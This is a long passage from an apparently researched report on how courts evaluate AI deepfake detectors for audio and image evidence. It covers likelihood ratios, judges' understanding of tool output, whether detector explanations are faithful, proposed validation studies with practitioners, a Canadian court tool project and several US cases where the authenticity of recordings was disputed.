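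Psychologists have tested how well lay people understand such statements about conventional forensic evidence. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2014, *On the interpretation of likelihood ratios in forensic science evidence*) gave 404 students and online participants a short summary of a burglary trial that included an expert's testimony. The evidence was either weak or strong, and the expert expressed its strength as a number, in words, in a table or on a visual scale. People's beliefs changed most nearly as the expert intended when the strength was given as a number. When the evidence was weak, some people's beliefs moved in the wrong direction, because they treated slight support for guilt as a reason to doubt it. The numerical format was least prone to this "weak evidence effect".

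Ordinary conversation helps explain the effect. If a referee offers only "limited support" for a job candidate, the employer assumes the referee had nothing better to report. An expert who uses the same words in court means only that the finding slightly favours one account.

This matters for authenticity tools, particularly when they do not flag an item. On a verbal scale that British forensic providers published in 2009, ratios from 1 to 10 count as "weak or limited" support and ratios from 10 to 100 as "moderate" support. The hypothetical tool's flag, with a ratio of 45, would be moderate support for "synthetic". The absence of a flag is about 9.8 times as likely for an authentic recording as for a synthetic one, so it would be weak or limited support for "authentic". If a mother offered a genuine recording and the tool did not flag it, people could mistake that weak support for a reason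 to suspect the recording, although the result should lower a 50% chance of a fake to 9%.

Judges have taken part in at least one study of this kind. *Understanding of forensic expert reports by judges, defense lawyers and forensic professionals* (de Keijser and Elffers, 2012) tested Dutch readers on conclusions phrased as likelihood ratios. Judges and lawyers often misread the conclusions and thought they understood them better than they did. Neither this study nor the one by Martire and colleagues used the output of a deepfake detector. A detector's ratio may be harder to interpret than a conventional one, because the reader also has to consider whether the detector was tested on the generator that might have produced the evidence.

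These findings support printing the number instead of a verbal label alone, but they do not show that readers will combine the number correctly with the rest of the evidence. The page could help by giving the resulting probability for two or three different starting probabilities. This would need to be tested with judges, who might misremember the extra percentages and still make the mistake.

### Marked regions and simple explanations

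Some tools draw a coloured patch over the part of a picture that looks altered, or write a paragraph of reasons. The patch shows the reader where to look, which is useful when the alteration is small, such as a single line on a receipt. But highlighting an innocent detail can make it seem suspicious.

Narang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *LayLens*, present a website that explains suspected deepfakes. FakeShield marks the suspicious area and writes a technical explanation, and a second model turns this into a few simple sentences with an emoji for each region. A third model draws what the picture might have looked like before anyone altered it. Fifteen people tried the site on ten pictures each. They preferred the simple explanation in 65.3% of cases, and 80% of them felt more confident about spotting deepfakes in future. They found the simple explanations significantly easier and clearer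 than the technical ones, but not significantly more accurate.

Every picture in the study was fake, and the study did not measure whether participants became better at telling fakes from real pictures. Their added confidence may therefore not have been justified. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) later tested FakeShield on pictures from ten recent generators and an equal number of authentic pictures. FakeShield caught only 41% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 19% of the authentic pictures. If it behaved the same way inside LayLens, LayLens would return about one in five genuine photographs with a supposed flaw marked, a friendly explanation of it and an invented "original".

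The invented original is the riskiest of these for a court. It is a new synthetic image, made on the assumption that the first program was right. A judge who has seen a photograph of a car with and without a dent may find it hard to forget the second picture. Participants found the side-by-side view helpful in 69.3% of cases, which is a reason for more caution with it in court.

The user study for XPlainVerse, the collection of edited photographs, compared explanations of different lengths. The longer ones described several visual flaws for technical users, and the simple ones gave a single reason in everyday language. Ten people from the researchers' own institutions gave 168 ratings on 29 examples, and Narang and colleagues report these preferences:

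| Purpose | Simple preferred | Complex preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to ordinary users | 46.5% | 38.3% |
| Useful for technical analysis | 7.5% | 73.9% |
| Best balance of evidence and readability | 14.5% | 54.2% |
| The rater's own preference | 33.6% | 49.3% |

The remaining ratings were for both, either or neither. The raters thought ordinary users would prefer the short version but more often preferred the long one themselves. With only ten raters, the small difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The raters were also researchers who work with such images, guessing what other people need. As a sensible compromise, a court could put a short reason on the first page and the full one behind it, roughly as LayLens does with a card that users can flip.

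Berger and colleagues collected data on more than 50,000 decisions by people who saw an AI system's reasons, in 16 versions of four tasks. These data are more useful here than preferences, which can't show whether an explanation helps anyone notice a wrong result. Overall, the reasons did not clearly make people better at separating good advice from bad. Dermatologists who saw an explanation with the AI's diagnosis were no more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone.

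One of these studies, on hotel reviews, included a control in which some participants saw randomly placed highlighting. Researchers could use the same control to test the regions that a detector marks. If judges trusted the detector just as much with a random region marked as with the real one, the real marking would not be informing their judgment.

### Whether a reason explains the score

A tool might flag a photograph of a reporter as a possible fake and explain that the number on the microphone is too sharp and flat for its worn surface. A lawyer can ask whether this is true of the picture and whether it is more common in fakes than in genuine photographs. Even if both are true, the number may not have affected the tool's score. In that case the explanation is not faithful, because it does not describe what produced the score.

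The microphone example comes from XPlainVerse, where an AI system had changed the number from 14 to 99. The model that wrote the explanation was given the original photograph, the editing instruction and a list of the differences, so its task was to find a visible reason for an answer it already had. A new sticker on a real microphone might look just as sharp and flat.

Detectors trained on such examples can learn to write convincing explanations without learning to find the evidence. LLaVA-1.6-7B had a detection F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right, of 96% on fakes from familiar generators but 25% on fakes from new ones. Its explanations stayed close in meaning to the reference explanations, with a similarity score that fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. But a stricter score, based on whether an explanation makes the same visual claims as the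 reference, fell from 0.36 to 0.20. A judge reading the explanations would have had little warning that the detector was no longer working.

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that used the same collection. For each of 200,000 images, teams submitted a verdict, a detailed explanation and a simple one. The winning team scored 0.94 on detection, averaged over real and fake images, and 0.98 on how simple its simple explanations were. It scored only 0.42 on making the same visual claims as the reference explanations.

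A low score on this measure, such as the 0.42, does not prove that an explanation was false. When five people independently explained the same ten fakes for XPlainVerse, with the original photographs beside them, their agreement on the measure was only 0.44. There are often several good reasons for calling an image fake, and the measure does not count a true reason that the reference leaves out. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different images and references.

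The design of the winning entry is a better reason for doubt, because one group of models produced the verdict and a different model wrote the explanation. At least one other leading team divided the work in the same way. In such a system the explanation is a second opinion on the picture. It may be a good one, but it cannot be an account of how the detector reached its score unless something connects the two. The fifth-placed team connected them by passing the detector's internal measurements to the model that wrote the explanation, but the competition did not test whether changing those measurements would have changed the explanation.

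Deng and colleagues tried to make the reasons easier to check. Their detector, Defake-o3, zooms in on suspicious parts of a picture before giving a verdict, then lists specific flaws with a box around each. To create training examples, they told Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview whether each picture was real or fake and had it write reasons for that answer. Three people then checked each boxed flaw in the fakes, accepting it only if the description matched what was in the box and the flaw was more specific to AI than something like smooth skin, which retouched photographs also have. Another model rewrote the reasoning to fit the accepted flaws.

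This procedure should produce reasons that are more often true, but it does not make them faithful, because the reasoning the detector learned to imitate was written after the answer. On pictures from ten recent generators, Defake-o3 caught 94% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the authentic ones. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 10, far better than FakeShield's 2. However, the test pictures were not court exhibits.

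Deng and colleagues also measured how persuasive the reasons were, using AI models in place of human readers. One model, GLM-4.6V, labeled only 7% of a sample of fakes as fake when given the pictures alone, but 82% when also given a single reason from Defake-o3. With reasons from FakeVLM, an older detector, the figure was 51%, even though GLM-4.6V rated the quality of those reasons at only 0.24 out of 1.

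All the pictures in this test were fakes, so persuading a reader always counted as a success. A court would also need to know what happens when the detector is wrong. Defake-o3 wrongly flagged about 200 authentic pictures in the main test, and nobody measured how persuasive its reasons for those were. If weak reasons can change an AI reader's answer so often, a fluent reason for a false alarm could persuade a judge who might have ignored a score alone.

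An examiner could test whether a reason is faithful by covering the cited flaw and running the detector again. If the score hardly changes when the number on the microphone is covered, that number probably did not cause the flag. Covering part of a picture is also an edit and may change the score by itself, so the examiner should cover other areas of the same size for comparison. The speech detector built by Negroni and colleagues avoids part of this problem because its total score is the sum of five separate scores. Even so, a large contribution from its "over-smoothed sound" network could have an innocent cause.

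A reason can be useful to a court even if it did not drive the tool's score. If the tool's stated reason is that a shadow falls the wrong way, a forensic examiner can measure the shadow without relying on the tool. If the shadow did drive the score, the court has to count the flag and the shadow as one piece of evidence, not two. Otherwise, the shadow may still be good evidence, but it does not explain the flag.

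### "Cannot tell"

A tool that always returns a verdict will return one even for a recording that is too short or too damaged to analyse. The general models in the Montréal study could answer "unsure" but almost never did, and Defake-o3 must always choose between "real" and "fake". When Defake-o3 finds no clear local flaw, it can leave out the boxes and give only a general impression of the picture, which avoids giving the reader an invented detail.

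Researchers sometimes discard uncertain answers too. In the deepfake experiment, participants could leave the slider in the middle to show that they thought a video was as likely to be real as fake. Berger and colleagues randomly counted each of those answers as "real" or "fake" in their analysis. That is reasonable for a study of two-way decisions, but it means the study did not measure the value of admitting doubt.

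Readers could misunderstand "cannot tell" as a sign that a recording is forged or that it is authentic. It might in fact be evidence of one or the other. If a tool gave no result for 20% of synthetic recordings and 5% of authentic ones, getting no result would have a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of "synthetic". The developer should therefore publish how often the tool gives no result for each group. Leaving those items out of the error rates would also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because giving no result in hard cases would improve its figures.

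### A specimen result page

The table compares a score shown alone with a more detailed page for the hypothetical tool, which flags 90% of synthetic recordings and 2% of authentic ones. The recording's details are invented. The last column gives the basis for including each element.

| Element | Bare report | Fuller report | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question tested | None | Did software generate this voice, or did the father speak these words? The test did not cover real speech that someone had cut and rearranged. | Champod and colleagues advise stating both accounts. Untested with judges. |
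| Result | "86% fake" | The tool flagged the recording. A flag is about 45 times as likely for a synthetic recording as for an authentic one (range 18 to 160). | Numbers worked better than words for lay readers in the study by Martire and colleagues. Untested for detectors, and the range is untested too. |
| What it means for the case | None | This is not the probability that the recording is synthetic. That would be 31% if the chance was 1 in 100 before the test, and 98% if it was 1 in 2. The court decides the starting point from the other evidence. | The Forensic Science Regulator recommends a disclaimer. The worked examples are untested. |
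| Test conditions | None | Version 3.2, at the threshold used here, flagged 180 of 200 synthetic and 4 of 200 authentic phone recordings sent through the same messaging service. | Benchmarks show that error rates change with the file and the generator. Whether judges use this information is untested. |
| Reason to check | None | From 0:14 to 0:16 the background hum stops while the voice continues. Noise-reduction software can also cause this. Nobody has tested whether it caused the flag. | The annotators for Deng and colleagues checked reasons in a similar way. No clear benefit from explanations in the data of Berger and colleagues. |
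| Limits | None | The tool often misses a single replaced word. The test included no generators released after March. | Developers and benchmark studies report such failures. The effect of the warning on judges is untested. |
| No result | Not available | The tool gives no result for less than three seconds of speech or if a component fails. It gave a result for all 400 test recordings. | A combined image detector gave confident answers after its components failed. How judges read "no result" is untested. |

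The fuller page omits the 86% score. The opponent's expert needs the score to check the work, so it belongs in a technical appendix with the threshold, where a hurried reader is less likely to mistake it for the answer. The page also omits verbal labels such as "moderate support", because the experiment by Martire and colleagues gives some reason to expect that labels for weaker results would mislead readers.

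A longer page may create two problems. A judge who reads only the first two lines will see the ratio of 45 and miss the warning, and a page full of careful figures could make the tool seem more authoritative than the bare score did. Putting the warning in the same sentence as the ratio would help with the first problem. Testing for the second would require an experiment in which judges form a view of a recording, see one of the two pages, and then decide again, with the tool wrong in a fair share of the cases. Berger and colleagues found that people gave way to correct advice 34% of the time and to incorrect advice 20% of the time. A good page would widen that gap, whereas a page that raised both figures equally would only make judges defer to the tool more often.

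## Studies with judges, lawyers and court staff

An authenticity tool can do well on benchmarks and present its results clearly but still be of little use in a hearing. Suppose a clerk runs a mother's recording through one before a custody hearing and tells the judge that the tool flagged it. If nobody tells the parties, the mother cannot respond. If they find out on the morning of the hearing, her lawyer has no time to find an expert. The tool's error rates don't measure either problem. A court also needs a tool that fits its timetable and evidence-sharing rules, that its users understand, and that the side it harms can realistically challenge.

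Interviews can uncover obstacles that a benchmark designer would never think of, but they record what people remember and believe, and a small sample cannot show how common a problem is. In design studies, judges and lawyers try drafts of a tool and say what confuses them, which can make the tool clearer but does not show whether it improves their decisions. A simulated hearing can show this because the researchers made the evidence and know which items are synthetic, but the participants know that no real case depends on their answers. A pilot in a live court has real stakes and deadlines, but it often remains unknown whether a disputed recording is authentic, so a pilot is better for measuring how people use a tool than how often they are right.

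### Public defenders and forensic software

The most detailed interviews are about software other than authenticity tools. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 13 American public defenders, who represent defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, and four technical or legal specialists who worked with them. The interviews covered programs that police and prosecutors use, mainly facial recognition and software that interprets mixed DNA samples.

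Jin and Salehi recruited participants through a national mailing list of defence lawyers and through personal contacts. They held 16 interviews between December 2022 and August 2023, most about an hour long. They asked about past cases and showed some participants storyboards, including one in which a defender picks difficult inputs for a DNA program and presents the program's errors in court. They coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes.

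Some participants had trouble even finding out whether the police had used software. Several believed that police departments hid their use of facial recognition. When the police treated a match only as a lead and a witness then picked the suspect out of a set of photographs, the prosecution relied on the witness, and most courts would not hear a challenge to the software. A clerk's private use of an authenticity tool could cause the same problem, because a flag that leads a judge to examine a recording more closely never becomes an exhibit.

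Defenders who did know about the software were often told that its workings were trade secrets. One participant described nondisclosure agreements so strict that an expert who found a fault might need the company's permission to tell the court. In other cases the information did not exist. One company had no bug reports, and one police force required its officers to keep only the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. An opponent would have the same problem if an examiner kept an authenticity tool's final score but not the settings that produced it.

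Independent experts were scarce because many people who understood the software worked for its makers or for the government. In one participant's jurisdiction, the court did not pay experts until the end of the case. Defence lawyers were also short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost 75% of county defender offices exceeded the recommended caseload, and a 2019 report that lawyers in New Orleans misdemeanour cases had seven minutes per client. A lawyer with seven minutes will not get through even a good nine-entry validation record unless a colleague or an expert has already read it.

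The participants wanted independent groups to test the software in conditions like those of their own cases. One participant had seen no study of how a widely used gunshot detector performs in big cities with tall buildings and loud traffic. They also wanted laboratories to use DNA software to test accounts of events besides the prosecution's, error rates that accounted for inconclusive results, and the range of values that a false positive could take. For an authenticity tool, the last request would mean publishing the highest scores it gives to authentic recordings. Jin and Salehi themselves recommend independent evaluation before any use in criminal casework.

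Participants also said that jurors hear a large likelihood ratio as certainty, and one gave the example of a ratio of 800 octillion (8 followed by 29 zeros). This seems to conflict with the experiment by Martire and colleagues, in which numbers conveyed an expert's meaning better than words did. Both findings can be right, because a juror may understand a ratio of 45 and still be overwhelmed by one of 800 octillion. The defenders were also giving impressions from trials, whereas Martire and colleagues measured changes in belief.

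Jin and Salehi interviewed no prosecutors, judges or laboratory staff, who might describe the same cases differently. Some of the complaints are also based on the assumption that the state owns the software, but in a custody case either parent might run the tool. The shortage of experts would probably be worse in custody cases, since many parents have no lawyer to look for an expert.

Later work has brought in more of the people involved without repeating these interviews for authenticity tools. In Ontario, a project on AI in criminal justice has brought together police officers, defence lawyers, prosecutors, judges and human rights advocates to draft recommendations for the provincial government, according to Unpublished's *When Evidence Can Be Deepfaked, How Do Courts Decide What's Real?*

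### What judges report

In early 2026, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges about deepfakes. The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence was considering a new rule, and several judges wanted to know more about the problem first, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* reported. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* gives the main results.

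The survey drew responses from 931 judges, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 (1.6%) had ever seen a party challenge audiovisual evidence as a deepfake, and two-thirds of those had seen just one challenge in 2024 and 2025. These figures count challenges, so they leave out any fake that nobody questioned. They also come from federal courts, which seldom decide custody. Erica Yew, a state judge in California, believes that AI-generated or altered evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, according to EIN Presswire's *National Center for State Courts raises alarm over AI-generated evidence*. This is only her impression, but it comes from a judge in the state courts, which handle family disputes.

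Of the 914 judges without such a case who answered the question, 82% would want the challenger to make some initial showing before they looked further into authenticity. Of the 679 judges who wrote comments, 42% described a minimal amount of evidence, such as an affidavit or technical evidence pointing to a fake. A reasonable argument was described by 35%, and only 3% would insist on an expert at this stage.

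A detector's printout could easily pass for technical evidence of this kind. If a party runs a genuine recording through five independent tools, each with a false alarm rate of 10%, the chance that at least one will flag it is 41%. A judge who accepts a printout as the initial showing should therefore ask how many tools the party tried. Esquire Deposition Solutions reports no question about detectors, so the survey gives no direct evidence of how judges would treat one.

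Judges who had not had a deepfake case favoured changing the rules by 55% to 45%, compared with 5 of the 15 judges who had. Esquire Deposition Solutions interprets this as a sign that experience makes judges cautious. However, the 95% confidence interval for the 5 of 15 runs from 12% to 62%, so the difference could be due to chance. Esquire also reports that eight of those 15 judges would require an initial showing and nine would not, which cannot be right because the total is 17.

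The Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts surveyed state court professionals and held focus groups. Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Survey of State Courts Report* (2026) lists malicious use of AI among the professionals' concerns. A survey of concerns cannot show how well court staff would use an AI tool to assess whether evidence is authentic.

### Detectors, examiners and bench cards

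Pamela Gates, an Arizona judge who chaired a state court group on AI-generated evidence, had looked at detection tools by late 2024. "I don't think any of them are ready for use in the court," she said in Gizmodo's *How Do We Stop Deepfakes From Tricking Juries?* The same article describes a test at Northwestern University in which four well-known detectors labelled between 71% and 99% of fake videos as real.

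Detectors have improved since then, but official guidance is still cautious. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* that the council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published advice on digital media evidence on 20 October 2026, with checklists for judges. In Lee's summary, the council considers commercial detectors useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether an item is real, particularly with high-quality video. A party who relies on a detector should have an expert explain its method and error rates.

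The council and Gates may disagree less than it seems, since a tool can be unfit to decide a dispute and still be good enough to prompt a request for the original file. The case for screening depends on what the court does after a flag. Suppose a family court uses the hypothetical tool to screen 5,000 recordings a year, 1% of which are synthetic. The tool flags 45 of the 50 fakes and 99 genuine recordings. If each flag leads to a request for the original phone, the 99 false alarms are a nuisance. If each leads to an examiner's report, the families or the court must pay for 99 reports on genuine recordings.

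Other proposals would move the human examination earlier. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor at Loyola, told Gizmodo that a party who alleges a deepfake should obtain a forensic expert's opinion well before trial, and pay for it unless the judge finds that the party cannot afford it. Grossman and Grimm proposed a pre-trial hearing at which the judge weighs the evidence on both sides. An earlier examination makes it more likely that the original phone still exists. But Delfino's plan could discourage a parent who genuinely suspects a deepfake, since the parent might be unable to afford an expert yet earn too much to be exempt.

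For forensic examiners, a detector's score is at most one part of the work. They also want the file's history, which is why the investigator Joseph Pochron complained about re-forwarded emails. A full examination can turn up reasons that the other side's expert can check, and a device log remains useful even if no detector has been trained on the generator in question. But the original is often gone by the hearing. Copying can also make detectors less accurate, so they may be weakest on the files that examiners can do least with. Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* reports that Judge Yew has suggested giving courts access to university experts for disputed media, modeled on the expert panels that judges already use in family and criminal cases.

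Judges can also ask better questions without new technology. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards, which are short lists of questions for a judge to use during a hearing. The card for unacknowledged AI evidence covers an item's source, its chain of custody (who has held it since it was made) and possible alterations, according to Runyon. EIN Presswire quotes questions about metadata and any forensic tools the party used to verify the item. If the answers are incomplete or worrying, the card suggests asking for clarification, supporting files or expert testimony. If a party answers with a detector's printout, the judge would also need the card for acknowledged AI evidence.

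Grossman suggested three further questions to Runyon: whether the evidence is too good to be true, whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is complicated or implausible. These questions are easy to ask, but genuine evidence can seem suspicious on all three. For example, a mother who fled a violent home without her old phone has no original, and her true explanation may sound complicated.

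The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence* offers this guidance to judges, administrators and lawyers. The center has also built a practice environment where judges can try AI tools before using them in court. National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* argues that such education matters more than new rules, since detectors are unlikely to overtake deepfakes soon. That may be right, but Runyon and EIN Presswire report no trial of whether bench cards reduce judges' mistakes.

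### The Canadian project

Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the research organisation CIFAR launched Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content on 19 November 2025, with $700,000 in funding over two years. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto leads the project with Grossman, and its members include computer scientists and legal scholars. They plan a free, open-source tool, designed for courts from the start, for everyone from self-represented litigants to clerks and judges. The project also deals with court documents in which a language model may have invented material.

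CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* argues that general-purpose tools are not precise enough for courts and are incompatible with legal procedure. It promises a tool that will support human judgement without replacing it. The University of Ottawa, where one of the team's members works, expects the team to work with lawyers and judges to make the tool fit legal procedure. The project's advisory board includes judges and organisations that help self-represented litigants, according to CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025).

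In March 2026 Grossman described the tool's planned design to Wilbur. The team would collect real documents and images, pair them with closely matched fakes, and train models on the pairs. The tool would report a confidence level and give concrete reasons, such as an odd shadow, a strange clothing texture or a time stamp that did not fit. The team would add audio later, although one of Grossman's examples of the problem is a recording of a spouse screaming at the children.

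The team also plans contests in which outsiders try to get forged material past the tool. Contests are a good way to find weaknesses, but they cannot provide a miss rate for ordinary cases because the entrants choose what to submit. They are especially important here because the tool will be open to everyone, so a forger could keep editing a fake until the tool stopped flagging it. A contest would give some idea of how long that takes.

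Grossman told CFJC Today that two years was enough for a "minimum viable product", and that the tool might not catch sophisticated criminals. It is meant to catch people in family court who make fakes on their phones with free programs. According to the launch announcement, getting "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way" to ruling out synthetic content would be real progress. That depends on the false alarm rate, which the announcement doesn't give. If a tool flags 60% of fakes and 2% of authentic items, a fake is 30 times as likely to be flagged as an authentic item, but only 3 times as likely if the false alarm rate is 20%.

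So far the team's published results are the evidence corpus and the detector benchmark, and neither involved court users. The latest news, from the end of October 2026, is about a working system that combines several algorithms, which vote on whether an item is AI-generated, according to Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'*. Grossman had tried it twice in real situations, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful.

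Two attempts are too few to show much about how often this will happen, since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 16% to 100%. Declining to answer may also have been correct, because Grossman had asked for a tool that identifies when its results are uncertain. But a tool that declines to assess most real exhibits would not help a parent. The team could get more answers by accepting a smaller majority, but the tool would then make more errors. Ali's experiment gives an idea of how steep this trade-off can be. Three detectors agreed on only 6.5% of the fakes, while any two agreed on 69.5%.

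Grossman told Global News that the team had become less confident that one tool could be the answer, and that somebody would still have to testify about why they believed an item was real or fake. This is awkward for a project meant for people who cannot afford experts, because a parent could use the free tool to find out that a recording deserves a closer look but would still need a witness to explain the result. In the next phase, the team will seek input from law enforcement and policymakers. It should also involve defence and family lawyers, because the obstacles that Jin and Salehi describe are hard for the people who run the software to see.

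### A staged protocol for testing with practitioners

The table shows one way to validate a tool with the people who would use it. The method is for tools that have already had acceptable error rates in benchmark tests. The last column shows the status as of November 2026.

| Stage | What happens | What to measure | Completed by any project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Judges, clerks, lawyers for both sides and self-represented litigants describe real disputes | Types of case, evidence available, deadlines, obstacles to a challenge | In part. Jin and Salehi covered the defence side, for other software. |
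| Design sessions | The same groups work with draft result pages and validation records | Misreadings, missing information, reading time | No published results. The Canadian team has an advisory board and plans more consultation. |
| Simulated hearings | Judges decide invented cases with known answers, and lawyers argue over the tool's result | Accuracy, reliance on right and wrong results, success of challenges | None reported for an authenticity tool. |
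| Closed cases | Researchers run the tool on old exhibits whose origin later became clear | Errors, missing files, frequency of "no result" | None reported. |
| Monitored pilot | A court uses the tool for screening only | Flags, delays, costs, requests for originals, complaints | None reported. Grossman's two attempts are the nearest thing. |

For the simulated hearings, researchers could have an actor record a threatening voicemail and then make a clone with the same words. Half the judges would receive a case file with the real recording, and the other half would receive the same file with the clone. Any difference between the groups' decisions would come from the recording and the tool's result, because the testimony is identical. The pairs the Canadian team is collecting would suit this design once they include audio.

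The tool should be wrong about some of the files, both by flagging genuine recordings and by missing fakes. Errors that a real tool has made are best, since they come with the scores and reasons that a judge would see. One group of judges would decide first and then see the result, a second would see the result first, and a third would never see it. Participants in the laboratory studies of reliance on AI advice had mostly answered before they saw the advice, so the group that sees the result first is especially important.

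In a study where each judge reviews 12 files and the tool is wrong about four, the tool would make errors far more often than a court should tolerate. An overall accuracy figure would mostly reflect this chosen mix, so researchers should report judges' decisions after right and wrong results separately. They should also record each judge's confidence and whether the judge asked for the original phone, which may be the best response to a doubtful result.

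A useful study would need many judges. Suppose it tests whether a better result page halves the share who give way to wrong advice, from the 20% that Berger and colleagues found to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each version of the page needs about 200 decisions in which the judge initially disagrees with a wrong result. If judges disagree with two-thirds of the wrong results, each version needs about 75 judges, and somewhat more because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other. Recruiting this many judges is ambitious, but 931 federal judges answered a survey.

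Studies of lawyers need a different task. One lawyer would defend the recording and another would attack it, each with the tool's validation record and a realistic amount of time. The researchers could plant a flaw in the validation record, for example by having it cover only English when the recording is in Portuguese. The share of lawyers who find the flaw and explain it to the judge would directly measure whether people can challenge the tool. Giving half of the lawyers an hour with an expert would show how much of the problem is due to the cost of expert help.

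Researchers can use real exhibits from closed cases if a confession or a recovered device has since settled what was genuine. Before starting, the researchers and the court need to agree on what to do if the tool's results cast doubt on a case that a judge has already decided.

In the live pilot, both parties should receive every result, along with the tool version and threshold that produced it, and a flag should lead only to a request for the original file. The court can follow up the flags to estimate how many were false alarms, but missed fakes are much harder to find. In the family court that screens 5,000 recordings, the tool leaves 4,856 unflagged, of which five are fakes, so an examiner would have to check nearly 1,000 unflagged recordings for each fake found. A pilot that reveals few missed fakes is therefore no evidence that the tool catches most fakes, and the miss rate has to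 come from tests on recordings already known to be genuine or fake.

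## Court cases in which authenticity was disputed

Courts have already ruled on several disputed recordings, apparently without help from an authenticity tool. The table sets out four American cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Case | Item | Challenge | What decided it | Detection tool or examiner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (California, September 2025) | Videos of a supposed witness, images and other exhibits | The judge herself suspected AI | Odd speech and faces, and metadata that did not fit | Accounts of the case mention neither | The judge found at least two exhibits fake and dismissed the case |
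| *Matter of M.S.* (New York, February 2026) | Three videos that appeared to show child sexual abuse | The mother and her boyfriend objected that someone might have altered them | The videos' unusual origin, and the lack of a witness who could vouch for them | An FBI agent testified, but nobody asked whether he had used a tool | The court ruled the videos inadmissible and dismissed the case against the mother |
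| Prosecution of Jaxen Cole (New Hampshire, September 2026) | A police video with an officer's imitated voice | The state called it a criminal deepfake | Unknown | A brief press report mentions neither | The jury found him not guilty |
| *State v. Amyda* (Iowa, October 2026) | A video of sexual abuse | The defendant said it could be a deepfake | The victim recognised her room, her clothing and his tattoo | A lawyer's summary mentions neither | The court upheld his conviction |

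### A judge who suspected the videos herself

Ariel and Maridol Mendones brought a housing claim in Alameda County, California, and asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. Their exhibits included videos in which a woman named Geri Haas appeared to speak in their support. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* quotes Judge Victoria Kolakowski, who observed that the speaker was monotone, did not pause where expected and seemed "generally robotic". The speaker's mouth also did not match the words. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, lists the numbers of the nine exhibits that Kolakowski came to suspect.

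Kolakowski sought evidence beyond her own impression before ruling. According to Mondaq, she ordered the plaintiffs to hand over all the metadata and ordered the person who took the images and videos, and the people identified in them, to appear in court. In July 2025 she told the plaintiffs to answer several questions and explain why she should not end the case.

The metadata of one video listed an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's reply that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with iOS 18 and needs a much newer phone. Either the metadata was accurate and those features could not be an innocent explanation for the robotic speaker, or it was false and someone had probably tampered with it. The judge also rejected Maridol Mendones's attempt to blame Haas for the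 video.

Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* reports that Kolakowski dismissed the case with prejudice on 9 September 2025, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the claim again. In early November she refused to reconsider, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*. Jeffrey writes that lawyers presented the video, but Legal Futures and Practice Source report that the plaintiffs represented themselves.

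The judge admitted that the court lacked the means for forensic analysis, but two fake exhibits were enough for her to impose a sanction that ended the whole case. She never had to decide whether the other suspect exhibits were genuine. A family court could not use this remedy so easily. If a mother fabricates one recording of threats, dismissing her application punishes her but does not establish whether her child is safe with the father. Jeffrey reports that Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, has warned that people could use cloned voices to make threatening recordings for restraining order cases, where a court would have the same difficulty.

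When Kolakowski became suspicious, she sensibly requested metadata and living witnesses, so a genuine video would still have had a chance to be accepted. Müller and Choong found that listeners often mistake genuine speech for fake, and a nervous person reading a statement aloud in a second language can easily sound robotic.

Her method depended on the forgery being crude. In *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026), the Canadian litigator Emily Hazlett says the obvious concern is what happens once the technology is good enough to remove such warning signs. A forger with a better generator could also change the metadata to show a newer phone. The order to appear in person is harder to get around, because the forger would need a real person willing to confirm in court what the video shows.

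### Why Iowa admitted a video

Brown explains that the woman in *Amyda* was asleep during the abuse and learned of it when she received the video. She could therefore identify what the video showed but could not testify to the events from memory. Police could not establish the file's digital history.

The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He also relied on the best-evidence rule, which in Iowa generally lets a party use a copy unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. He argued that there was such a question because modern AI can produce convincing fakes.

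The Iowa Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 9 October 2026. It held that a recording's distinctive characteristics and the surrounding circumstances can authenticate it without an eyewitness or a camera operator. On the second argument, it acknowledged the risk of convincing AI fabrications but held that speculation about what the technology can do does not raise a genuine question about a particular video. The defendant needed some evidence about this video, such as an inconsistency in the file or a reason to think somebody had forged it.

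### Why New York excluded three videos

Eight months earlier, New York's highest court had reached the opposite result by four votes to three. The Erie County social services department accused a mother of failing to protect her two children from her live-in boyfriend. Its only evidence of abuse was three videos, time-stamped 2019, that appeared to show him abusing her 14-year-old daughter in the family's living room.

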